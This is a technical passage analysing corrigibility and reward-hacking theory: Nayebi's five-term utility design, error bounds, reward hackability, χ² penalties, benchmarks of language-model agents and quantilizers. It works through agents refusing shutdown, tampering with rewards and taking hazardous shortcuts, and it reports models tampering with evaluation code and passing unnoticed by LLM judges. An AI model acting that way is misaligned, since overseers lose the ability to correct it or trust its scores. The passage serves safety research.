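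Suppose the two auxiliary utilities are whether someone can still reach the off switch and whether the drone's values are unchanged, both of which Nayebi suggests. The drone then gets no penalty for an ordinary delivery, but it also gets none for leaving a parcel on the road. If the task term overvalues deliveries, the drone picks the true statements most likely to get approval. Nayebi replies to this kind of worry that the low-impact term blocks messages that are true but steer the human towards irreversible outcomes. The term does so only when the outcome changes an auxiliary utility, and the designer must still choose a set of utilities that registers every serious harm and no successful delivery, because the theorem doesn't provide one.

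Very small impacts also require very large weights. If the smallest impact that registers is 0.0005, the low-impact term needs more than 4,000 times the weight of the task. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed size or ignoring impacts below a threshold. Rounding up penalizes a trivial side effect as much as a larger one, while a threshold lets the agent cause small side effects without penalty.

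### Is a single reward really the problem?

Nayebi motivates the five terms with an impossibility result about agents that maximise a single reward, added up over time with a discount factor. The result concerns worlds with three features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 for ever
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward
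- catastrophic states, which people consider terrible but which earn a positive reward

Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every world of this kind. The agent refuses to shut down whenever staying on is worth more than 0. It tampers with its reward as soon as it can, because nothing else earns as much reward. If something valuable lies beyond a catastrophe, it goes through the catastrophe to get it. In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi called this "basically a formalization of the paperclip maximizer argument".

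Nayebi's result depends on badly chosen rewards, which give the agent nothing for shutting down and something for catastrophes. Holtman had already described agents that maximise one discounted sum of rewards and meet all five conditions in his model. These agents are consistent with Nayebi's result because Holtman's reward compensates the agent after someone presses the button, so shutting down isn't worth 0. But they show that a single reward can be enough, so it's hard to call Nayebi's solution the first without adding that it covers agents with partial information.

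Nayebi's own solution also has the agent maximise a single number, which in each round is the sum of five weighted terms. In the version with many rounds, the agent maximises the discounted sum of these totals. Nayebi acknowledges that the sum is linear, but argues that the impossibility result doesn't apply because the gaps between the weights make the four safety terms dominate the task term.

The gaps make the agent wait in a single round, but they wouldn't stop it from tampering. With the example weights, the agent can earn at most 29 in a round. Suppose it could replace all later totals with 60, and the discount factor is 0.9. Behaving well forever is worth at most 29/(1 − 0.9) = 290. If the agent tampers, it loses at most 44 in the first round and then earns 60 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 540, so its total is at least 496. An agent that counted the replacement as real reward would tamper.

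The agent in Nayebi's theorems gains nothing extra by tampering with the signal it receives, because it maximises the fixed formula and not that signal. An agent with only a task reward would also gain nothing by tampering if it treated that reward as a fixed formula. Separate terms still help engineers, who can test how well the agent has learned to defer separately from how well it does its task. But the single-round guarantee comes from what the terms reward and how much weight each one has, so a designer who wrote the same sum as one function would get the same agent.

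### How accurate the learned terms must be

Nobody can write down all five terms exactly, so Nayebi extends the theorem to an agent that has learned them imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest gap between the learned and true utility functions over all possible histories, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The agent fails if it doesn't wait, tells a lie or has an impact. Nayebi's bound is

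$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

With margins of 16, 8 and 1, the first bracket is about 1.19. If the agent plans perfectly and the designer wants a failure probability of at most 1%, the largest error must be below about 0.002. The true function ranges from −44 to 29, so the learned one must be accurate to about one part in 35,000 of this range on every history. Even the best weights would loosen this requirement by less than a factor of three if $c_{\min}$ stayed at −0.5.

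Part of this strictness comes from Nayebi's proof. The theorem measures planning error against the true utility function, so that error already includes the effects of learning the wrong function, and the bound counts those effects twice. Measuring planning error against the learned function instead allows the same argument to work with a 2 in place of the 4, which raises the limit to about 0.004.

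The learned function can have far larger errors and still make the agent wait. Every history in which the agent waits scores at least 16 points higher than every history in which it doesn't. If every error is smaller than 8, the learned function still ranks all the waiting histories higher, and an agent that plans perfectly with it always waits. The 0.002 bound comes mostly from the low-impact term, which has a margin of only 1. A designer who mainly wants deference can therefore learn a good enough function much more easily than the combined bound suggests.

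Even this easier problem requires a limit on the largest error. According to the abstract, Nayebi proves the guarantee for terms learned to a given mean-squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. But the theorems assume a limit on the largest error, and the full proofs in the appendix of the July 2025 version contain no step that derives this limit from an average.

Even when the mean-squared error is small, the error on a rare history can be very large. Suppose the mean-squared error is 0.0001, so a typical error is about 0.01. A history that comes up once in a million times could have an error of 10, because 10² × 0.000001 = 0.0001. An error that large is more than enough to reverse the agent's choice about impact, and a pair of them could stop it from waiting. Training usually controls only the average error, so a small mean-squared error doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition.

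### Adding up the rounds

Nayebi's last main theorem covers agents that play many rounds and can create other agents. Such an agent adds up its five terms over all the rounds, with each later round discounted by a further factor of γ. It can now gain by surviving to collect more rewards for waiting.

Suppose the dispatcher on duty will shut the drone down if it asks for approval this round, and the next dispatcher will approve everything. The task is worth 0 throughout, and γ is 0.9. If the drone asks, it earns 20 for waiting and 8 for telling the truth, or 28 in total this round. It is then off, so its deference term is 0 in every later round. Even if it still earns 8 a round for telling no lies, its total is 28 + 8 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If it instead acts without asking this round and waits for approval in every later one, it earns −20 + 8 = −12 now and 28 a round afterwards, so its total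 is −12 + 28 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 240. The drone therefore avoids asking this round, because staying on lets it earn the reward for waiting in later rounds.

The agent in the theorem maximises the discounted sum of all five terms, so planning ahead can lead it to give up a safety term now for more utility later. The design could be defended on the grounds that the safety terms test only the present step, but that defence would work for an agent that satisfied those terms separately in each round before it considered the future. A designer could give a switched-off drone as much utility as a waiting one, similar to Armstrong's compensation, but that is a different utility function and would need its own proof.

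Nayebi deals with such incentives by assuming that the future counts for little. Let $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$ be the largest size that a round's total can have. Changing one move could change each later round by up to twice this amount, so the theorem requires every margin to satisfy

$$\Delta_j\;>\;\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With the example weights, $B_{\max}$ is 44 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/89, or about 0.011. This means the agent can give the next round at most about a hundredth of the weight it gives the present one.

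No weights can raise the limit above 1/11. Call the smallest margin $m$. Since $|c_{\min}|$ is at most 1, the formula for $\Delta_3$ implies that $\alpha_4$ is more than $m$. The formula for $\Delta_2$ then implies that $\alpha_3$ is also more than $m$, and $\alpha_2$ is larger still. The formula for $\Delta_1$ implies that $\alpha_1$ is more than $2m$. Adding these up, $B_{\max}$ is more than $5m$, so the theorem requires

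$$m\;>\;\frac{10\,m\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds only if γ is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Designers who want an agent to plan ahead commonly use 0.9 or more.

The appendix from July 2025 gives a looser limit on γ of 1/3 when $c_{\min}$ is −1. Nayebi gets this by raising one weight at a time to make one margin large enough. But raising any weight also raises $B_{\max}$, which raises the threshold that the other margins have to exceed. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range. This can't help much, because the range has to fit all three margins one above another, so it is at least $3m$ wide. Even if changing one move could alter the reward in each later round by at most $3m$, γ would have to be below 1/4. The same version suggests, as future work, widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this can't satisfy the condition either.

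These limits are stricter than necessary in some cases. In the example with two dispatchers, the drone keeps asking as long as γ is below 2/3, even though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### What the bound gives for five rounds

When the margins are large enough, Nayebi bounds the probability of any failure in $T$ rounds by

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\;\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t},\qquad \varepsilon_0=\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

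The printed derivation does not show why the possible loss in later rounds is proportional to the probability of failure, but this is easy to justify. Correcting a bad move changes later rounds only when the agent would have made that move.

Suppose γ is 0.01 and there are five rounds, with the same weights as before. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.89, which leaves margins of 15.1, 7.1 and 0.11. Their reciprocals add up to about 9.2. The last sum is 1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 + 100,000,000. The product of the two sums is about 930 million. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, the combined error could be no more than about 10<sup>−11</sup>.

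This is because an agent with such a small γ gives its total for the fifth round only a hundred-millionth of the weight it gives its total for the first. Measured from the start, misbehaving in the fifth round lowers its score by less than a millionth of a point. A planner could be almost perfect by this measure and still misbehave in the fifth round every time. The bound grows in proportion to the error, as Nayebi points out for the single-round case, but each extra round also multiplies the bound by about 1/γ, which is always more than 11.

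The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, measured from 0 (full oversight) to 1 (no oversight). If no failure occurs, the probability that this measure ever exceeds a level λ over T rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. Nayebi correctly describes this as strictly bounded away from 1, but for a level of 0.9 and five rounds the bound is about 92%, and it gets closer to 1 with more rounds.

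### The condition for net benefit

In a single round, an agent can benefit people under fairly mild conditions. Let $g$ be the average task utility when the agent doesn't fail. The human still benefits on average if the failure probability is at most $g/(B+g)$, which is one third when $g$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 1.

For many rounds, Nayebi redefines $g$ as the worst-case task utility across time, and the theorem guarantees a benefit only if $g\ge B$. If $g$ measures the value of a single round, it cannot exceed $B$, because $B$ is the most a round can be worth. The condition then holds only if $g$ equals $B$, which means that every round without a failure is expected to be as good as possible. In that case the theorem also allows no error, because the permitted error is proportional to $g-B$.

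Nayebi instead explains the condition by describing $g$ as a minimum total across time. A total can exceed $B$. For example, five rounds worth at least 0.3 each add up to at least 1.5. But the proof multiplies $g-B$ by the sum of the discount factors for all the rounds, which makes sense only if $g$ is the value of one round. If $g$ is a total, the condition can hold, but the proof doesn't establish the conclusion.

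The condition is so demanding because the proof assumes that shutting the agent down at the start could have been worth the maximum, $B$, in every round. A vigilant human stops the agent whenever stopping is better, so a proof that used this fact directly might need only a weaker condition. The February 2026 version has the same requirement, margins and limit on worst-case error as the July 2025 version.

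### From theorem to system

For agents that create other agents, Nayebi requires each new agent to inherit the same five terms and to be corrigible on its own. This may not make the group corrigible. Ebadian, Hammond and colleagues show that in an off-switch game with several agents, individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible together once they respond to each other strategically. The agents in that game defer because they are uncertain what people want. Agents that earn a large reward for waiting might behave differently, but Nayebi's condition on each separate agent doesn't establish that a group of them would be corrigible.

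Nayebi has become more cautious about applications. The July 2025 abstract called the design "the first implementable framework for corrigibility", and the paper proposed a way to estimate each term in a language model. It suggested estimating deference from the probability that the model assigns to stopping, truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved facts, and the task term with the usual reward learned from human preferences. The paper acknowledged that the truthfulness and impact measures worked for short chats but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

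The 2026 version drops these proposals. Nayebi now writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" (large language models) and recommends using them as a guide to what developers should estimate. The next step would be to find ways to learn the terms well enough, then use the error bounds to decide which failure rates are acceptable for a particular use. The current bounds are too loose for this when agents play several rounds.

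*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper by another research group for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, has since proposed a different construction. It argues that existing work "does not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives", and describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance. The method uses the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without penalty. Nayebi's agent, by contrast, gives up performance whenever a safety term conflicts with the task. If an ordinary delivery counts as an impact, that agent prefers not to deliver at all.

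## When the written objective is only close to the intended one

The difference between the largest error and the average error matters for every agent that maximises a written objective instead of the intended one, not only for Nayebi's agent.

### Close in every case

Write $U(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under the intended objective and $V(\pi)$ for its value under the written one. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises $V$, and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises $U$. Then

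$$U(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$ on the written objective, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. The agent's regret, which is the value people lose because it follows its policy instead of the best one available, is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

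For example, suppose every error is at most 0.1. Leaving a parcel on the porch is worth 1.0 but scores 0.9, and leaving it by the gate is worth 0.81 but scores 0.91. The drone chooses the gate, and the regret is 0.19. The regret can't exceed 0.2, because the porch's score can be at most 0.1 too low and the gate's at most 0.1 too high.

The bound holds however capable the agent is. If the agent falls short of the best written score by up to $\delta$, its regret is at most $2\varepsilon+\delta$. Errors in step rewards are more serious because they add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 on every step can change the total by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the regret could be as high as 2.

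The difficulty is the assumption that the error is small in every case, including cases nobody has seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic examples, the written reward is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

### Close on average

Suppose a drone's usual action is worth 0.9 under both the written and intended objectives. A rare action, such as dropping the parcel on a cyclist, is worth −9 under the intended objective but scores 1.0 under the written one. The rare action appears once in 1,000 training cases, so the average error is 10/1,000 = 0.01.

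The drone compares 1.0 with 0.9, picks the rare action, and gets −9 instead of 0.9, so the regret is 9.9. If 0.01 were the largest error, the regret would be at most 0.02. The drone's choice is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent does well on the written objective by doing something bad under the intended one.

If the rare action appeared even less often in training, the average error would be lower but the regret would still be 9.9. Fluri and colleagues (2024) study this combination of low training error and high regret in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

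To get a guarantee from an average error, a designer also needs coverage, meaning that the training cases include every action often enough. If each action makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the cases and the average error is $a$, no action's error can exceed $a/p$, so the regret is at most $2a/p$. For the drone, $a$ is 0.01 and $p$ is 0.001, which gives a bound of 20. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error of 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the drone's.

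*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for reward models. It combines the model's squared error in training with a coefficient for how far the new policy has moved from the training cases. In the drone's case, the mean-squared error is 0.1, and its square root is about 0.32. For a policy that always takes the rare action, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is this root multiplied by √1,000 (about 31.6), which gives 10, exactly the written objective's error for that policy.

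Poor coverage is worse when the data are noisy. In the usual model of human preferences, an answer whose true score is one point lower than another's wins a single comparison 27% of the time. If the data contain only a comparison that the worse answer won, all the evidence favours it. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that one sample of a poor choice can mislead many methods of learning from preferences, even when the data cover the good choices well.

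### Ranking policies in the right order

The written objective may not need to be accurate, as long as it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two objectives hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the written objective counts only the attic, the written and intended objectives are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the written objective counts the attic and the bedroom, the two objectives never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

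But this changes if the robot can randomise. It could always clean only the kitchen, or it could clean only the attic half the time and nothing the rest of the time. The first plan is worth 1 to the owner and the second 0.5, but they score 0 and 0.5 on the written objective.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, and neither objective values all policies equally, then the pair of objectives is unhackable only when both rank all policies in the same order.

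The proof is short if the agent can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. If the objectives never disagree, they share a best policy and a worst one, and we can rescale both objectives so that the best is worth 1 and the worst 0. Suppose another policy is worth $a$ under one objective and $b$ under the other. If $a$ and $b$ differ, let the agent follow the best policy with probability $(a+b)/2$ and the worst one otherwise. This mixture is worth $(a+b)/2$ under both objectives, which lies between $a$ and $b$, so the objectives disagree about whether the mixture is better than the original policy. Therefore $a$ must equal $b$ for every policy. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion, with a longer proof, for policies that depend only on the current state. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid this conclusion.

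The result is less alarming than it may seem, because a hackable objective can have no regret at all. Suppose a drone can leave a parcel on the porch, which is worth 1 under both objectives, or fly home with it, which is worth 0 under both. Leaving it by the gate is worth 0.5 under the intended objective and 0.6 under the written one. The pair is hackable because the written objective ranks the gate above a 55% chance of the porch and a 45% chance of flying home, while the intended objective ranks it below. But a drone that maximises either objective always chooses the porch.

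Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". But it doesn't follow from the theorem that hackable rewards can't be safely optimized. They say their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable objective doesn't always lead to hacking.

One way to make the problem more manageable is to restrict the agent to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that there is then always an unhackable objective that ranks the policies differently from the intended one without ranking them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies, for example, always lie on one line. If the intended objective prefers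 one of the two, a written objective that distinguishes between them must either rank them the same way or reverse the ranking, which makes it hackable. The corrected theorem shows only that a suitable objective exists, and a designer who doesn't know the intended objective may be unable to find one.

The other change is to ignore small disagreements, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does for errors in an agent's model of its environment. For objectives, the limit $\varepsilon$ on the largest error is again enough. Suppose the intended objective prefers policy A by more than $k$ and the written one prefers policy B by more than $k$. The difference in value between A and B then changes by more than $2k$ from one objective to the other. But each policy's value can be off by at most $\varepsilon$, so the difference can change by at most $2\varepsilon$. Such a disagreement is therefore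 possible only if $k$ is less than $\varepsilon$.

### Leaving something out

Some written objectives are wrong because they omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that improves some features of the world without regard for the rest. In its model, more of any feature is better for people, but resources are too limited for the agent to increase them all.

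Suppose a delivery company can trade quiet for speed, one for one. Both start at 0, and their sum can't exceed 0. The utility to people is $-2^{-s}-2^{-q}$, where $s$ is speed and $q$ is quiet, so each extra unit of speed helps half as much as the one before, and each lost unit of quiet hurts twice as much as the one before. The written objective counts only speed.

| Speed | Quiet | Utility to people |
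|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −5 | about −32 |
| 10 | −10 | about −1,024 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove conditions under which this happens for every incomplete objective of this type. The main condition is that, for any given level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. The omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough, and the agent must keep optimising. Under these conditions, people's utility ends up below any given level, whichever features the designer included.

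A noise regulation that prevented quiet from falling below −1 would limit the damage in the table to 0.5. The theorem also doesn't apply if the intended utility function has a finite range, because no state can then be worse than its lower limit, though people could still lose as much as the full difference between the best value and the worst.

The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their utility is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to 0, so the total falls to about 14.1. It falls no further because pushing a feature below 0 would again use up part of the 100.

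Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that further assumptions restore a guarantee. If the agent leaves every omitted feature unchanged, and the written objective is correct for those fixed values, any gain in the written objective is an equal gain for people. This requires the agent to protect features its designers may never have thought of.

Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective, each time including the features they currently care about most relative to the resources each one needs. In the delivery example, they would switch from speed to quiet once quiet became scarce. The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. If it can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off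 immediately.

### Too many cases to sample

Designers could look for errors by testing more cases, but there may be too many to test. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies people and AI agents who exchange messages until they roughly agree on how well a task is going. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when a task has many possible states and the agents can take only a limited number of samples.

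To support this, Nayebi constructs a task with $D$ states in which two agents disagree only slightly, about something with a probability of around $e^{-D}$. Agents that learn by sampling then need a number of samples that grows like $e^{D}$ before they send their first message. With 50 states, this is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> samples. Nayebi also proves that for a broad class of methods, the amount of communication can grow in proportion to the number of states, even if the agents have unlimited computing power.

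These results don't justify the word "inevitable", because they show only that some large tasks are difficult cases. A state with a probability of $e^{-50}$ also has almost no effect on an average of scores between 0 and 1. It becomes dangerous when an agent makes it common, as the drone did with its rare action, and the sampling result doesn't cover that change in probability.

Nayebi's recommendation to concentrate tests on the states that matter most for safety is still sound. It includes adversarial sampling, which deliberately looks for failures. If half of the drone's test cases had used the rare action, the average error would have been 5 instead of 0.01, and the testers would have noticed. But this approach adds the assumption that testers know which cases to look at.

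### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers can also keep the agent near situations where the written objective is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues begin with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. They assume the written and intended rewards have a positive correlation $r$ under the base policy's behaviour. They call an objective hackable only if maximising it leaves people worse off than the base policy would.

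Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, and let $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviations of the intended and written rewards under it. With $U$ and $V$ now standing for average rewards, their theorem is

$$\frac{U(\pi)-U(\pi_0)}{\sigma_U}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_V}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy $\pi$ departs from the base policy $\pi_0$. For a single choice, it is the sum of $\pi(a)^2/\pi_0(a)$ over all actions $a$, minus 1. It becomes very large if the agent often does something the base policy rarely does. The theorem doesn't cover policies that do anything the base policy never does.

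Suppose the drone's base policy takes the usual action 50% of the time and the rare action 0.1% of the time. Otherwise it flies home, which is worth 0 under both objectives. The correlation is then about 0.81, and the base policy is worth 0.44 to people on average.

| New policy | $\chi^2$ | Change in intended value guaranteed by the theorem | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the usual action | 1 | at least +0.27 | +0.46 |
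| Always the rare action | 999 | at least −11.5 | −9.44 |

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore have the agent maximise the written reward minus a penalty of $\sigma_V\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Always taking the usual action now scores 0.9 − 0.26 = 0.64, and always taking the rare one scores 1.0 − 8.32 = −7.32. The best policy under the new score takes the rare action about 0.24% of the time, more often than the base policy does. People still get 0.88 on average, twice what they got under the base policy.

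However, the designer has to know the correlation $r$. If they estimate it from 100 flights, there is a 90% chance that none includes the rare action. In that case, the two objectives agree on every flight, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the penalty disappears. The theorem therefore replaces an assumption about the largest error with one about the correlation, which can depend just as heavily on rare cases.

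Language model developers use a similar penalty, usually based on KL divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved. This penalty is less effective against rare outputs that receive very high scores. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) simulates a model that produces bad outputs 1% of the time, with a written reward that gives each one 6 points. Suppose good outputs score 0 and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy then multiplies each output's probability by $e$ to the power of its score and rescales the results to sum to 1. The bad outputs get a weight of 0.01 × $e^6$, or about 4.03, compared with 0.99 for the good ones, so their share rises from 1% to about 80%.

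Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, for example, the written reward was average speed, and the intended one was based on total commuting time. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could go faster. The table gives the intended reward in each environment, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on intended reward |
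|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The $\chi^2$ penalty improved on the base policy in all five. In this column, the penalty applies to how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, not just to how it chooses among actions in a given situation. This was especially important for insulin, because giving slightly less each time is a small change in the agent's actions but can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

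These figures are medians of five runs at the penalty strength that worked best. A designer who didn't know the intended reward couldn't choose the strength this way. A policy can also do better than the base policy and still perform poorly, as the pandemic results show. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for what people want, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit that reward model too.

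Later work tries to improve on this method. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of written objectives that correlate well enough with the intended one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that penalties like Laidlaw's often couldn't both prevent hacking and find the best policy in the environments it tested. Its own method, which checks individual training updates before accepting them, found the best policy without needing a safe base policy.

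### Reward hacking in current models

Some written objectives reward the wrong behaviour even in ordinary cases. According to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, an article from November 2026, tests of language models almost always score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. A model that is 20% sure of an answer then gets an average of 0.2 points for guessing and 0 for admitting that it doesn't know. If the test deducted half a point for a wrong answer, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 points, and the model would score higher by admitting that it doesn't know. The research the article describes, published in *Nature*, recommends telling models exactly how the test scores their answers.

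Agents with tools have more ways to exploit a score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a check, working out the answer from information stored near the task, or tampering with the evaluation code. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with more reinforcement learning, did so substantially more often. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about hard ones, just as a low average error is weak evidence about rare actions.

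*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures both objectives in small text-based worlds where the agent sees one reward and the researchers keep another hidden. Leading models earned high visible rewards in several worlds while failing the hidden safety objectives. In a test of whether agents allow interruptions, some models got high hidden scores only because they had misunderstood the environment. Further reinforcement learning didn't fix the failures in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models quickly settled on a strategy that earned a good visible reward before they had tried the safe one.

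Outside such worlds, researchers seldom have the hidden reward to compare against. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that they often ask another language model to read an agent's reasoning afterwards and decide whether it cheated. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the hacks came with an explicit rationale, so a judge that relied on finding one could miss the other 28%.

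## Guarantees that hold even if the objective is wrong

Using a χ² penalty to keep an agent close to familiar behaviour works only if the designer knows how well the written objective matches the intended one. Some designs instead limit what the agent can do relative to a policy that people already trust, so their safety proofs hold whatever the written objective rewards.

### Sampling from the best tenth

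The simplest such design is the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a base policy, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by the written objective, keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, and picks at random from the remaining actions. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

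Under its base policy, the drone takes the usual action 50% of the time, drops a parcel on a cyclist 0.1% of the time, and otherwise flies home. Dropping the parcel scores highest on the written objective and the usual action scores second, so the best tenth of the probability is made up of 0.1% for dropping the parcel and 9.9% for the usual action. Scaling these up to a total of 100% gives a 1% chance of dropping the parcel and a 99% chance of the usual action.

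| q | Chance of the rare action | Average written score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base policy) | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 0.001 or less | 100% | 1.00 | −9 |

The proof takes one line. Let $D(a)$ be the base policy's probability of action $a$, let $Q(a)$ be the quantilizer's, and let $c(a)$ be any harm that is never negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probabilities it keeps by $1/q$ and drops the rest, so $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$ and

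$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

When q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base policy's. For the drone, the base policy's expected harm to cyclists is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, and the quantilizer's is 0.09, which equals the limit.

This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Among policies that keep every possible harm within this limit, none scores higher on the written objective than the quantilizer. A policy that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before would exceed the limit if all the harm came from that action. Every permitted policy must therefore keep each action's probability at or below $1/q$ times what it was before. The best-scoring permitted policy raises the highest-scoring actions to that cap, which is what a quantilizer does.

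This also makes it useful to know an objective's average error. If the drone's written objective has an average error of 0.01 under the base policy, a 0.1-quantilizer's average error is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The quantilizer's written score is 0.901, so its value to people must be at least 0.901 − 0.1 = 0.801, and its actual value is 0.801.

A satisficer might reach its target by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will usually avoid this if its base policy hardly ever does it. If the base policy is a human operator with a one-in-a-billion chance of building a maximiser, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one-in-100-million chance.

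### When ordinary actions have large hidden effects

The calculation from average error uses the size of the errors, so overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out. But a designer may know only that the base policy turns out well overall. Suppose half its actions have hidden benefits worth 10 and the other half have hidden harms worth 10, so the base policy breaks even. If the written objective ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 10 every time. Its expected harm is still within ten times the base policy's, but it gets none of the benefits that offset the harms under the base policy.

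Carey (2019) works out when this matters in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* If the written objective never underestimates an action, or does so only by a limited amount, some quantilizer has the best guarantee. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the base policy has any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either copying the base policy or maximising the written objective has a better guarantee than anything in between.

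Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games, by having them imitate only the recordings that scored highest on the written objective. In a pinball game, for example, the written objective was the game score, but players could run it up by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents that maximised the written objective gamed it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but in the pinball and driving games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game of the three in which the theorem offered a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated quantilizers, so the pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that errors from the approximation can outweigh the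 benefit of selecting high-scoring recordings.

### Many steps

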